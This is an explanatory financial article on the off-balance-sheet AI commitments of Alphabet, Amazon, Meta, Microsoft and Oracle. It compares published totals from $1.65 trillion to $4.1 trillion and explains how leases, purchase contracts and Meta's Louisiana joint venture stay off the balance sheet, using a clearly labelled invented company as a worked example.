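# Big Tech's $3.2 trillion of hidden AI debt: what the November 2026 report counts and what it means

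## The November 2026 report and its $3.2 trillion figure

Large AI models run in data centers, which are buildings full of specialized chips with their own power supply and cooling. Alphabet (the owner of Google), Amazon, Meta (the owner of Facebook), Microsoft and Oracle are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centers and the equipment inside them, using both profits and borrowed money. They have also committed to large future payments under contracts to rent data centers that are still under construction and to buy chips and servers that suppliers have not delivered. US accounting rules keep most of these commitments off the balance sheet, which lists what a company owns and owes, until the building opens or the goods arrive. The press calls them "hidden debt", but a more neutral name is "off-balance-sheet commitments".

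A November 2026 report put the hidden AI-related debts of large technology companies at $3.2 trillion, nearly double the level six months earlier, with infrastructure spending running far ahead of AI revenue. The report's publisher, method, list of companies and the dates of its underlying accounts are all unconfirmed. This is a serious gap because such totals depend heavily on which companies and contracts are included. Several other counts from 2026 have known components, which make it possible to work out roughly what such a total contains and whether $3.2 trillion is believable.

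### The terms, in the accounts of an invented company

Suppose a company called Harrow rents out computing power. Its *balance sheet* lists what it owns and what it owes on a given date. At the end of 2026, Harrow has $40 billion of buildings and servers and $10 billion in the bank, so its assets total $50 billion. It owes bondholders $15 billion. That debt is a *liability*, a present duty to hand over money or something else of value. The remaining $35 billion belongs to the shareholders.

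On the last day of 2026, Harrow signs a ten-year lease on a data center. A developer will finish the building at the end of 2028, and Harrow will pay $1 billion at the end of each year from 2029 to 2038, or $10 billion in all. US data center leases historically ran for 10 to 15 years, according to Fortune (2026), but the big technology companies now push for shorter first terms with options to renew because AI hardware has a useful life of only four to six years.

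Harrow's contract has no exit clause, but signing it does not change Harrow's balance sheet, because Harrow cannot use the building yet. The $10 billion appears in the *notes to the accounts*, the pages that explain the balance sheet, in a sentence about *uncommenced leases*, which are leases that have been signed but have not begun. Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) compares this to a family that has agreed to rent a vacation house for the next five summers. The family does not list that rent next to its mortgage, and a bank deciding on a loan does not give the two the same weight.

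When the developer hands over the building at the end of 2028, the lease moves onto Harrow's balance sheet at less than $10 billion. Harrow records a *lease liability* equal to the present value of the rent, which is the amount that would exactly cover all the payments if invested now at a given interest rate. At 5 percent, that is $1 billion × (1 − 1.05⁻¹⁰) / 0.05, or about $7.7 billion. If nothing else has changed, Harrow's liabilities rise from $15 billion to $22.7 billion, and it also records an asset of about the same size for the right to use the building. When Harrow signed the lease, the same rent had a present value of only about $7.0 billion because the payments were two years further away. Several of the main counts of hidden debt add up undiscounted payments, so they would include the full $10 billion.

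Harrow also orders $4 billion of servers for delivery in 2028. This *purchase commitment* also stays in the notes until the servers arrive. When Harrow pays for them, the $4 billion counts as *capital expenditure*, or capex, which is money spent on long-lived assets. Suppose Harrow's business brings in $9 billion of cash in 2028, and the company spends $4 billion on these servers and $3 billion on buildings of its own. Its *free cash flow*, which is cash from operations minus capex, is then 9 − 7 = $2 billion. This is the money left over for shareholders and lenders, and it can be negative even at a company with healthy profits. Amazon and Alphabet both had negative free cash flow in the second quarter of 2026, according to *美国科技巨头AI“隐性债务”近3万亿美元* (陈, 2026), an article on China National Radio's website. It was Alphabet's first such quarter in its decades on the stock market.

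Under an ordinary operating lease, Harrow's $1 billion a year in rent comes out of cash from operations and doesn't count as capex. So a company that rents its data centers has lower capex than one that builds the same data centers itself, and anyone who judges the scale of construction from capex alone will miss the rented part.

A customer agrees to pay Harrow $6 billion for computing in the new building over its first five years. That $6 billion is *backlog*, which is revenue under contract that Harrow has not yet earned because it has not yet supplied the computing. Companies like to compare their backlog with their commitments, but the two can cover different periods. Harrow's backlog covers the $5 billion in rent for the first five years, and the remaining $1 billion pays for only part of the $4 billion in servers. Harrow owes another $5 billion in rent for the second five years and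 has not signed a customer for that period.

### Why the companies are building

Customers want the computing, and Matt Britzman, an equity analyst at the investment firm Hargreaves Lansdown, called demand "extremely strong" in City AM's *Big Tech buries billions in AI debt as bubble fears mount*. Signed orders partly support him. At the end of March 2026, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon had a disclosed backlog of about $1.45 trillion in cloud computing and other services, according to IT之家's *AI热潮推高谷歌、微软等美国五大科技巨头隐性债务，总规模达1.65万亿美元* (2026), a Chinese technology site's summary of a Japanese study. The companies say future revenue will cover what they have promised to pay, and Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, has denied that its investments are speculative.

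They are also racing each other for a limited supply of chips and sites, which has driven up their spending. In May, Goldman Sachs expected the biggest technology firms to spend $700 billion on AI in 2026, twice what they spent in 2025, according to Axios' *AI's $1 trillion risk keeps growing* (2026). By September, 陈 gave a market forecast of $769.2 billion in capex for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, with perhaps $1 trillion to follow in 2027. One data center can cost tens of billions of dollars. Much of the appeal of a lease is that an outside operator provides the land, building and power equipment, so the technology company can get its computing without raising all of that money at the start.

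### Nikkei's study of July 2026

Before November, the best known count of the resulting promises came from Nikkei, the Japanese business newspaper. Its reporters used the recent financial statements of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, along with other materials, to estimate the companies' hidden debt. *Five US tech giants' hidden debts soar to $1.65tn* (Yamada, 2026), published on July 21, put the total at $1.65 trillion, eight times the level of four years earlier. That implies hidden debt of a little over $200 billion at the start of the period and average growth of about 68 percent a year. Nikkei compared the total with the roughly $1.35 trillion of debt on the five companies' balance sheets, but others dispute that comparison.

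Meta had about $420 billion of off-balance-sheet commitments, nearly three times its recorded debt. Oracle had $273.3 billion at the end of May, more than thirty times its level four years earlier. That leaves about $957 billion of the total for Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft together. 陈 gives about $250 billion for Alphabet but does not make clear whether that figure is Nikkei's own.

Oracle's rise comes from Stargate, a data center project it is carrying out with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in buildings it leases from outside operators. Meta's example is a $27 billion data center in Louisiana. *不透明融资增加，美五大科技巨头“隐性债务”达1.65万亿美元* (倪, 2026), citing Nikkei's article, reports that Meta owns 20 percent of the venture building the center, with an American investment firm as its partner, and will use its computing power under a long lease.

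Nikkei acknowledged that its data included some estimates, but these probably don't affect the total much, since an outsider reached the same number from public documents. Kam Leung of Finterm, a vendor of financial data software, went through the five companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. In *No, Big Tech Isn’t Hiding $1.65 Trillion of Debt* (2026), Leung found that leases yet to begin came to $821.4 billion and contracts for purchases and construction to $829.2 billion, which add up to $1.65 trillion. Leung objects strongly to the word "debt", but the addition is correct. It also shows that about half of Nikkei's count was future rent and about half was orders and building contracts.

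Yamada warned that the study's figures might rise further, because Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft were about to publish their second-quarter accounts. The total rose almost at once to $2.14 trillion when Leung used Alphabet's new filing in the same calculation. Alphabet alone had added about $490 billion in one quarter.

### From $1.65 trillion to $3.2 trillion

The November report may be an update of Nikkei's study, but this is an inference from the size and timing of the figures. Its $3.2 trillion is 1.94 times Nikkei's $1.65 trillion, which most people would describe as "nearly doubled". Nikkei used accounts to the end of March for every company except Oracle, whose financial year ends in May. Accounts to the end of September, six months later, would have been ready for a November report. If the later count included more companies or more kinds of contract, part of the doubling would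 come from the broader coverage and not from new commitments.

The implied growth is fast enough that the figure calls for some care. At the average pace of the previous four years, the total would have risen from $1.65 trillion to about $2.1 trillion in six months. Reaching $3.2 trillion in that time requires a rate that would nearly quadruple the total in a year. Alphabet's summer filing makes a sharp acceleration plausible, because it alone showed as much growth as the earlier pace would have produced across all five companies in six months. But more than $1 trillion would still have to come from the other four companies and Alphabet's following quarter.

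Other counts from the summer suggest that much of the increase to $3.2 trillion had already happened by then. In August the bank Morgan Stanley, using the latest filings, put the total for the same five companies above $2.7 trillion, or about three years of their cash from operations at the current rate, according to 观点网's *大摩：AI相关表外承诺规模突破3万亿美元* (2026). Alphabet alone accounted for $890 billion, mostly purchase commitments. In September the rating agency Moody's put the five-company total at about $2.8 trillion, according to All-Weather Media's *Moody's warns of AI credit risks* (2026). The $3.2 trillion figure is roughly 14 to 19 percent higher than these two estimates.

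Both firms also counted guarantees, which Leung's reconstruction of Nikkei's total leaves out. Some of the gap between $1.65 trillion in the spring and $2.7 trillion in the summer therefore probably reflects a broader definition. The November report overstated the growth if it compared a new figure based on the broad definition with Nikkei's narrower one, but the near doubling would be remarkable if both figures used the same definition. Without the report's method, readers can't tell which comparison it made, so the $3.2 trillion figure is better supported than the claim that the total nearly doubled.

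The US Federal Reserve's November Financial Stability Report, which included a section on data center financing for the first time, gives good support for the level of the $3.2 trillion figure. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Fed staff found more than $1 trillion of uncommenced leases at seven companies, plus more than $2 trillion of two other kinds of commitment. These were take-or-pay contracts, under which a buyer pays for an agreed quantity whether or not it uses it, and residual value guarantees, which are promises to make up the difference if an asset is worth less than an agreed sum at a set date. The seven companies were the five in Nikkei's study and the chip companies Broadcom and Nvidia, and the count ran to the end of June 2026.

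Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, described the $3 trillion in a speech as the "potential maximum nominal value" of these obligations. "Nominal" means that the later payments are not discounted, so Harrow's lease would count as $10 billion rather than $7 billion. "Potential maximum" refers to the guarantees, which cost a company their full amount only if the asset behind them turns out to be worthless. The Fed cautioned that the sums are "not directly comparable" with debt. A total of $3.2 trillion for large technology companies in the autumn is consistent with this count, whichever of the companies it covers, and presumably needs the same caveats.

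### Measurement and interpretation

Only a fairly narrow part of these reports is measurement. Companies disclose the rent due on leases that have not begun and the payments due under many of their purchase contracts, and anyone can add these up, as Leung did. The "AI-related" label is a little less precise, because a company may report one sum for all its purchase commitments without separating AI chips from everything else it has agreed to buy.

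Both "hidden" and "debt" are judgements. The amounts are in published documents, and Yamada called the practice legitimate under accounting rules while suggesting that ordinary investors may miss the risk. Morales (2026), in *AI tech companies have ‘hidden debt’ worth around $1.65 trillion, report claims*, stressed that the commitments will fall due once the data centers start operating, which is the main reason for treating them like debt before they legally become a liability. Commentators differ on how alarming the same numbers are. Stanciuc (2026), in *Big Tech is hiding $1.65tn in off-balance-sheet AI debt*, compared the practice with "the trick that toppled Enron", the American energy company that collapsed in 2001 with large debts outside its balance sheet, but added that what the technology companies are doing is all legal. 倪 also mentioned Enron, but described its case as essentially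 different from theirs. Britzman told City AM that the off-balance-sheet arrangements look "modest in scale" next to the companies' cash flows.

Nikkei's article also mixed the two. Alongside its totals, it raised the concern that some demand for AI computing is circular, because Nvidia and the technology giants invest in data center operators and AI companies, which then spend the money on Nvidia's chips and the giants' cloud services. According to IT之家's summary, Nikkei said this makes real final demand hard to judge and increases the risk of overbuilding. That may well be right, but a note about uncommenced leases doesn't show it.

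The November report's claim about revenue compares infrastructure spending, which appears in the companies' accounts, with AI revenue, which depends on what one includes. A cloud customer may pay a single bill for AI and ordinary computing, and an advertising business may earn more because of AI without selling AI products. The gap between spending and revenue will vary with how such income is counted.

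## How leases, chip orders and joint ventures stay off the balance sheet

Meta's quarterly reports to the US Securities and Exchange Commission show how these commitments build up. At the end of March 2026, Meta had $182.88 billion of leases that had not begun and $237.67 billion of other contracts that it could not cancel (Meta, 2026). By the end of September, the leases had reached $355.7 billion and the other contracts $454.5 billion, according to *Meta готується витратити рекордні $825 млрд на інфраструктуру штучного інтелекту* (InternetUA, 2026), a Ukrainian site's summary of a Bloomberg report. Rijo (2026) noted in *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows* that most of the $454.5 billion relates to AI infrastructure.

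Together the two sums rose from $420.6 billion to $810.2 billion in six months, a factor of 1.93. That almost exactly matches the growth in the November report, and the sums cover the same two categories at both dates. Meta would make up only about a quarter of a $3.2 trillion total, so its figures can't confirm the claim for the other companies. But they make a near doubling more plausible than it looked from Nikkei's count alone.

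None of the $810.2 billion is a liability on Meta's balance sheet. One accounting rule covers the leases, another covers the purchase contracts, and a third determines whether Meta must include the debts of joint ventures that build data centers for it.

### Leases

US companies used to be able to keep many leases off the balance sheet for their full term. In February 2016, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), the private body that writes US accounting standards, issued ASC 842, which requires tenants to record an asset and a liability for most leases. BDO's *Accounting for Leases Under ASC 842* describes this as the most significant change the standard made for tenants. But a lease still stays off the balance sheet from the time a tenant signs it until the tenant can use the property. This delay mattered little when companies mostly rented finished offices and shops, but it can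 last years when a developer has yet to build the data center.

The tenant records the lease on its *commencement date*, the day the owner makes the property available for use. EY's (2023) guide to the standard explains that the tenant has a financial obligation from that date because it has received the right to use the property. Before then, the owner has not provided anything to pay rent for.

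For accounting purposes, a lease begins when the tenant gets access to the property, even if the contract gives a later date. Deloitte's *8.4 Recognition and Measurement* gives the example of a retailer whose lease legally begins on June 30, but whose landlord lets it in on March 1 to fit out the shop. The accounting lease begins on March 1. By the same logic, a technology company that gets access to a finished data hall in March to install its servers has a lease liability from March, even if it pays no rent until the summer.

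The effect on the accounts is easiest to see with Harrow, the invented company that rents out computing power. Suppose it signs for 15 years instead of ten. It signs at the end of 2026, gets the building at the end of 2028, and pays $1 billion at the end of each year from 2029 to 2043. The payments add up to $15 billion. To find the liability, Harrow's accountants discount each payment back to the end of 2028. At 5 percent, the first is worth 1/1.05, or $0.95 billion, and the fifteenth is worth 1/1.05¹⁵, or $0.48 billion. The sum of all 15 is given by the annuity formula, in which P is the yearly payment, r the interest rate and n the number of payments:

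Present value = P × (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ) / r = $1 billion × (1 − 1.05⁻¹⁵) / 0.05 ≈ $10.4 billion

| Date | Event | Right-of-use asset | Lease liability | Uncommenced leases in the notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | Harrow signs the lease | 0 | 0 | $15.0bn |
| End of 2027 | Construction continues | 0 | 0 | $15.0bn |
| End of 2028 | Harrow gets the building | $10.4bn | $10.4bn | 0 |
| End of 2029 | Harrow pays its first rent | $9.9bn | $9.9bn | 0 |
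| End of 2038 | Harrow pays its tenth rent | $4.3bn | $4.3bn | 0 |
| End of 2043 | Harrow pays its last rent | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The new asset and liability are equal at the start, so shareholders' equity does not change. Over 2029, interest at 5 percent adds $0.52 billion to the liability, and the $1 billion rent payment then reduces it to $9.9 billion.

The liability depends on the interest rate. Harrow uses the rate built into the lease if it can work that out, and otherwise the rate at which it could borrow a similar sum against collateral. The liability would be $11.1 billion at 4 percent and $9.7 billion at 6 percent.

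Until the lease begins, Harrow has to describe it in the notes. ASC 842, as cited by Deloitte, requires tenants to disclose information about leases that have not yet begun but "create significant rights and obligations" for them. According to Deloitte's *Hindsight Is 2020*, this includes the tenant's involvement in designing or constructing the property. The standard requires a year-by-year schedule of future rent only for leases that have begun.

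At the end of March, Meta disclosed $182.88 billion of leases that had not yet begun, with start dates from 2026 to 2036 and terms from just over one year to 30 years. That isn't enough information to calculate the present value of the total, but a rough estimate is possible for some later leases. BTW Media reports that in July Meta signed about $68 billion of further data center leases, which will begin in 2027 and 2028 and run for 18 to 20 years. If the rent is the same every year and the interest rate is 5 percent, those leases will add a liability of $42 billion to $44 billion to the balance sheet when they begin. They also account for most of the growth in Meta's uncommenced leases from June to September. Arkolith's *Meta's $279B AI Leases Test the Balance Sheet* gives the June total as $278.99 billion.

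A lease can reach the balance sheet before the building is finished. If the tenant controls the building during construction, ASC 842 treats the tenant as the owner of the construction work, and it must record the unfinished building as an asset and the developer's funding as a liability. A tenant can have control, for example, because it could take over the partly built property at any time, or because the developer could not use the building for anything else and has a right to payment for the work so far. Companies that want to disclose a project only in the notes therefore have to be careful how much control they take over its construction.

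Some future payments stay out of the liability even after the lease begins. The tenant counts payments for an optional renewal period only if renewal is "reasonably certain", which is a high threshold. The tenant also leaves out charges that depend on usage, such as most electricity bills.

International rules would not bring uncommenced leases onto the balance sheet any sooner, because the International Accounting Standards Board's lease standard, IFRS 16, also records them at the commencement date. Harrow's liability would be $10.4 billion under either system. The two systems differ in how the cost then affects reported profit. US rules divide leases into *finance leases*, which closely resemble a purchase, and *operating leases*, which are all the others. EY notes that tenants make no such distinction under IFRS. If Harrow has an operating lease, it reports a level cost of $1 billion a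 year under US rules. Under IFRS 16 it would report $0.69 billion of depreciation every year plus interest on the remaining liability, a total of $1.21 billion in the first year and $0.74 billion in the last. A US company with many new operating leases therefore looks more profitable in the early years than it would under international rules.

### Purchase commitments

Harrow's $4 billion order of servers for 2028 is what Leung calls an *executory contract*, meaning one that neither side has carried out yet. Harrow has no duty to pay until the supplier delivers, so it has no liability. If the supplier went bankrupt in 2027, Harrow would get no servers and would owe nothing.

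On delivery, Harrow adds $4 billion of equipment to its assets and $4 billion to *accounts payable*, the liability for bills it has not yet paid. When it pays, both its cash and its accounts payable fall by $4 billion. An order can therefore appear on the balance sheet as a liability for only a few weeks. At the end of March, Meta's liabilities included $16.04 billion for property and equipment it had not yet paid for, compared with the $237.67 billion of non-cancelable commitments in the notes.

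An advance payment does appear on the balance sheet before delivery. If Harrow paid its supplier a $1 billion deposit, it would replace $1 billion of cash with an asset called a prepayment. Similarly, one of Meta's multi-year purchase agreements requires it to hold $5 billion in escrow, an account it can't draw on for other purposes, until it has met its obligations. Meta's balance sheet lists the $5 billion as restricted cash, but the obligation itself appears only in the notes.

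Meta's commitments also include a large amount of cloud computing from other companies, and this kind of purchase may never become a large liability. Suppose Harrow agrees to buy $2 billion of computing a year for five years and pays monthly. It records the cost as the supplier provides the computing, so its liability at any time is about one month's bill, or $0.17 billion. Harrow never records the other $9.8 billion or so as a liability all at once, as it would with a lease, even though it may be just as firmly bound to pay it.

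A contract for computing capacity can be a lease or a service agreement. ASC 842 treats it as a lease if it gives the customer control over the use of an identified asset for a period of time. A customer that has exclusive use of a particular cluster of servers and decides what they do probably has a lease. If the supplier can choose which machines to use, the customer is buying a service. Two contracts for the same amount of computing at the same price can therefore appear on different lines of the notes, and only the lease will later produce a large liability.

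The US standard for disclosing these contracts, ASC 440, deals with *unconditional purchase obligations*. These are commitments to pay fixed or minimum amounts for future goods or services, and they include take-or-pay contracts. A company must disclose an obligation under this standard if all of the following are true:

- The company can't cancel it, or could do so only in some remote event, with the supplier's permission, by signing a replacement contract, or by paying a penalty large enough to make cancellation unlikely.
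- The parties negotiated it as part of arranging finance for the facilities that will provide the goods or services.
- It has more than a year left to run.

The notes must then give the nature and length of the contract, the fixed amount due in total and in each of the next five years, any variable payments, and the purchases already made under it. FASB encourages companies to give a present value as well but does not require it. This is one reason outsiders who add up purchase commitments get undiscounted totals.

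The condition about finance makes the standard narrower than its name suggests. A 15-year electricity contract would meet the condition if the power company used it to borrow money for a new plant, but an ordinary chip order from an existing factory might not. Separate SEC rules cover much of the rest by requiring management to discuss material cash requirements under known contracts. The SEC required a standard table of these commitments until 2020, and companies now have more freedom in how they group and describe what they owe.

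The main figure in Meta's March report, $237.67 billion, excluded about $24 billion of infrastructure contracts that Meta signed in April, after the reporting date. It also excluded an obligation to buy up to $14.72 billion of cloud capacity over five years, which will shrink if the supplier can sell some of that capacity to other customers. Meta disclosed both amounts alongside the main figure. InternetUA's headline total of $825 billion for September counts the conditional cloud purchase at its full $14.7 billion, which is why it is higher than the $810.2 billion from leases and non-cancelable contracts alone.

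An order can become a bad deal before delivery. Suppose the market price of Harrow's servers halves in 2027, leaving it committed to pay $4 billion for equipment worth $2 billion. If Harrow planned to resell the servers, US inventory rules would require it to record a $2 billion loss at once. No equivalent general rule covers servers that Harrow will use itself, so a loss would normally appear only after delivery, and only if the servers were then not expected to earn back their cost. International rules are stricter and require a company to record a liability as soon as the unavoidable cost of a contract exceeds the benefits it expects, although a low market price would not be enough if Harrow could still use the servers profitably.

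### Joint ventures and the test for consolidation

A technology company can also arrange for a separate legal entity, often called a special purpose vehicle (SPV), to own the data center and borrow the money. If the company has to *consolidate* the entity, it adds all of the entity's assets and debts to its own balance sheet, including the part that belongs to other owners. If it doesn't have to consolidate the entity, it generally shows only the value of its own stake.

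Whoever holds most of the votes in an ordinary business consolidates it. This rule works badly for an entity that exists to hold one building, because contracts may have fixed nearly everything the owners could vote on. FASB introduced a separate test for such entities in 2003, after the collapse of Enron, which had used them. The test, since revised, is now part of the consolidation standard, ASC 810.

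The test applies to a *variable interest entity*, broadly one that has too little of its owners' money to finance itself without further support, or whose owners lack the usual control over it or the usual exposure to its profits and losses. A company must consolidate the entity, as its *primary beneficiary*, if it meets two conditions: it has the power to direct the activities that most affect the entity's economic performance, and it bears losses or has a right to benefits that could be significant to the entity. A company could meet both conditions with a 20 percent stake, or fail one or both with 80 percent.

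A company must meet both conditions to consolidate another entity. A tenant that guarantees most of a building's value is exposed to large losses, but it does not consolidate the building's owner if someone else makes the most important decisions. The outcome can therefore depend on a judgement about which decisions matter most.

### Meta's $27 billion data center in Louisiana

Meta announced the Louisiana joint venture in October 2025 (Meta, 2025). Funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm, own 80 percent of it, and Meta owns the rest. The venture will build and own a campus called Hyperion in Richland Parish. Each side will pay its share of the $27 billion in development costs, which cover the buildings and long-lived equipment for power, cooling and network connections. Those costs do not include servers and chips, so Meta presumably has to buy them itself. Meta has since committed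 more than $50 billion to the site, according to *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project* by Opportunity Louisiana, the state's economic development agency.

Meta contributed land and unfinished construction to the venture, and the Blue Owl funds contributed about $7 billion in cash. The venture paid Meta about $3 billion in cash. These figures fit the 80/20 split. If $7 billion bought 80 percent, a 20 percent stake was worth about $1.75 billion, close to the $1.83 billion at which Meta valued its stake at the end of 2025. In effect, Meta exchanged nearly $5 billion of land and construction work for about $3 billion in cash and a 20 percent stake.

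An SPV, rather than Meta, borrowed most of the rest of the money. Press reports reposted on invest24 say Morgan Stanley arranged more than $27 billion of debt and about $2.5 billion of equity for the SPV. Meta's announcement likewise described the debt as part of the capital that Blue Owl was raising from the bond investor PIMCO and others. Borrowing $27 billion in its own name would have increased Meta's long-term debt of about $59 billion by nearly half.

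Meta will rent the whole campus. The leases begin in 2029, and each has a first term of four years with options to renew for up to 20 years in total. The rent for the first term is about $12.31 billion, or roughly $3.1 billion a year if spread evenly. Four years of rent would cover less than half of the $27 billion cost, even before interest on the debt. Twenty years at the same rent would bring in about $62 billion. The investors therefore need Meta to renew, or some protection if it leaves.

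Their protection is a residual value guarantee, which covers the first 16 years of operations. Its threshold for the whole campus starts at about $28 billion and declines over time. If Meta ends a lease or does not renew it, and certain other conditions are met, Meta may have to pay the venture the amount by which the property's value falls short of the threshold. Suppose Meta left the whole campus when the threshold had fallen to $24 billion. If the campus was then worth $15 billion, Meta would owe up to $9 billion, and if it was worth $26 billion, Meta would owe nothing. The guarantee does not cover a fall in value while Meta remains a tenant.

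The financing seems to have depended on this promise. Bloomberg Law's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) reported that the guarantee "made all the difference" in setting off a bidding war among lenders.

Meta accepts that the venture is a variable interest entity but does not consolidate it, because Meta says it lacks the power to direct the venture's most important activities. In its judgment, those activities are decisions about *remarketing* the campus (finding later tenants or selling individual properties), which Meta does not control.

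There are reasonable arguments for and against this view. Meta's leases largely determine the venture's income while Meta is a tenant, so the owners' biggest uncertainty is how much the campus could earn after Meta leaves. But Meta manages the construction, will manage the finished property and will be its tenant, and remarketing may not matter for 20 years if Meta keeps renewing. The short first term strengthens Meta's position because the owners might need to find someone else sooner. It would be harder to argue that remarketing mattered most if the lease were fixed for 20 years.

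Meta's auditor, Ernst & Young, singled out this judgement in its report on the 2025 accounts. Wallstreetcn's *$27 billion data center project not consolidated!* (2026) called this a rare warning to Meta. The auditor labelled the matter a "key audit matter", in Wallstreetcn's translation, which means that auditing it required especially difficult or subjective judgement, not that the auditor thought Meta had reached the wrong answer.

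At the end of March 2026, Meta's balance sheet showed a $2.37 billion investment in the venture, while the notes gave a maximum possible loss of $45.99 billion. That maximum includes the investment, the $12.31 billion of rent and the $28 billion guarantee. This leaves about $3.3 billion for construction money Meta has yet to contribute, which is close to the unpaid part of its 20 percent share. The $45.99 billion is an upper limit, and the guarantee threshold will already have started to fall by the time Meta could leave. Nikkei's figure for Meta presumably includes the rent but not the guarantee, which is more than twice as large.

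*Meta Pushes Its Largest Data Center Project Off Its Books*, an article in the property trade publication Bisnow, described the money behind such vehicles as debt that "will never officially appear" on the technology companies' balance sheets. That is probably true of the bonds, but part of what Meta owes the venture will appear in 2029, when the leases begin. If Meta counts only the first four years, pays equal rent at the end of each year and uses a 5 percent interest rate, it will record a liability of about $10.9 billion. It will add rent for later years if it becomes reasonably certain to renew the leases.

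Meta would add the guarantee to its lease liability only if a payment became "probable", and it has recorded nothing so far because it considers a payment improbable. The later rent and the guarantee can both stay off the balance sheet. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that Meta will renew after four years, and an even chance that the campus will be worth less than the threshold if it leaves. Renewal is then not reasonably certain, and the chance of a guarantee payment is only 20 percent, so Meta would record neither. IFRS 16 instead includes the amounts that a tenant expects to pay under a guarantee, which could bring part of it into the liability sooner.

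Meta would have to consolidate the venture if it gained control of remarketing decisions, for example by buying out the Blue Owl funds. US rules require Meta to keep checking whether it must consolidate.

Meta has repeated the structure. In March 2026 it set aside $1.48 billion of land and unfinished data centers that it planned to contribute to another company for joint development. In July, Meta (2026) announced a venture with the investment firm BlackRock for a campus in El Paso, Texas. Meta would contribute land and construction work worth about $2.3 billion to the venture.

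| | Louisiana | El Paso |
|---|---|---|
| Partner | Blue Owl funds | BlackRock funds |
| Meta's share | 20% | 20% |
| Development cost | $27bn | $14bn |
| Debt raised | More than $27bn | $12.5bn |
| Partner's initial cash payment | $7bn | $4.9bn |
| Cash paid to Meta | $3bn | $1bn |
| First lease term | 4 years | 4 years |
| Longest possible lease term | 20 years | 20 years |
| Initial guarantee threshold | $28bn | $13bn |

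In both deals the guarantee threshold starts close to the amount of debt, which suggests Meta and its partners set it mainly to protect the lenders. The El Paso campus should begin operating in 2028, so Meta will probably have to record a liability for its first leases there a year before the Louisiana leases begin.

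## Why published totals differ, from $1.65 trillion to $4.1 trillion

Meta's commitments are the sum of two numbers in one filing. Totals for several companies are less settled, and those published between May and November 2026 range from $1.65 trillion to $4.1 trillion. Much of the difference is real growth, as the leases and orders of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle rose by about $1 trillion between the spring and summer counts. The rest depends on which companies and contracts each count includes.

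Few of these counts are public in their original form. Nikkei published its study as an article, but Morgan Stanley and Moody's write mainly for clients, and everyone else gets their figures from the press. 虎嗅网's *AI狂欢的定时炸弹* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, goes through Morgan Stanley's May count, and Axios covers its August count. All-Weather Media gives the breakdown of the Moody's total. 董's *AI暗雷！美科技巨头表外负债膨胀至3万亿美元，约为年资本开支的5倍* summarizes a Wall Street Journal analysis of August 18 that covered nine companies. The $4.1 trillion figure is the least well sourced. It circulated in late October on a site that collects items from other outlets, and it has no known author, method or list of companies.

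In this table, "the five" are the companies in Nikkei's study.

| Published in 2026 | Counted by | Companies | Uncommenced leases | Purchase commitments | Guarantees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Moody's | The five | $662bn | Not counted | Not counted | $662bn |
| May | Morgan Stanley | The five, Nvidia | $822bn | $982bn | Not counted | $1.80tn |
| July | Nikkei | The five | $821bn | $829bn | Not counted | $1.65tn |
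| July | Leung, after Alphabet's new filing | The five | Split unknown | Split unknown | Not counted | $2.14tn |
| August | Morgan Stanley | The five, Nvidia, Broadcom | $1.1tn | $1.7tn | Included | About $3tn |
| August | Wall Street Journal | The five, Nvidia, Broadcom, AMD, SpaceX | $1.2tn | $1.9tn | Not in the total | About $3tn |
| September | Moody's | The five | About $1.1tn | $1.57tn | $137bn | $2.8tn |
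| Late October | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | $4.1tn |
| November | Federal Reserve staff | The five, Nvidia, Broadcom | Over $1tn | Over $2tn, with guarantees | In the previous column | Over $3tn |
| November | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | $3.2tn |

### The spring counts, company by company

Morgan Stanley's $1.80 trillion and Nikkei's $1.65 trillion are almost the same count, except that Morgan Stanley included Nvidia, which had $155 billion of purchase commitments. Without Nvidia, Morgan Stanley's figure for purchase commitments falls from $982 billion to $827 billion, close to the $829.2 billion in Leung's reconstruction of Nikkei's total. Morgan Stanley's $822 billion for leases and Leung's $821.4 billion differ only by rounding. Leung also added up the same two categories for the companies' 2022 financial years and got $206.3 billion,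 which confirms Nikkei's eightfold rise.

Morgan Stanley's company figures, together with Leung's for Microsoft and Yamada's for Oracle, make it possible to split most of the July total.

| Spring 2026 | Uncommenced leases | Purchase commitments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $183bn | $238bn | $421bn |
| Microsoft | $197bn | $142bn | $339bn |
| Oracle | $261bn | About $12bn | $273bn |
| Alphabet and Amazon together | $181bn | $437bn | $618bn |
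| All five | $822bn | $829bn | $1,651bn |

Oracle's purchases in this table are approximate because they are its total minus its leases. Alphabet had $332 billion of the orders in the combined row, which leaves roughly $105 billion for Amazon. 陈 put Alphabet's entire hidden debt at about $250 billion, which is too low for this count because Alphabet's orders alone exceeded that.

The five companies have made quite different kinds of commitments. Nearly all of Oracle's are rent, while Alphabet's are mostly orders for equipment. Microsoft's total is larger than Oracle's, but Oracle has committed far more relative to its revenue. Morgan Stanley calculated that counting uncommenced leases as investment would raise capex from 33 percent of revenue to 44 percent at Microsoft and from 76 percent to 189 percent at Oracle, according to 虎嗅网.

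### What drove the rise

Moody's baseline from last year and its September count extend the series backward and forward. Both cover the same five companies, so the spring figures fit between them. The summer lease figure here is the $2.8 trillion minus purchases and guarantees.

| The five companies | End of 2025 | Spring 2026 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncommenced leases | $662bn | $821bn | About $1,090bn |
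| Purchase commitments | $528bn | $829bn | $1,570bn |
| Of which Alphabet | $73bn | $332bn | $707bn |
| Leases and purchases | $1,190bn | $1,651bn | About $2,660bn |
| Guarantees | $51bn | Not in the count | $137bn |

Leases and purchases together grew by about 39 percent from the first column to the second and 61 percent from the second to the third. They more than doubled over the whole period, using the same definition and the same companies, so a near doubling in six months needs no special explanation.

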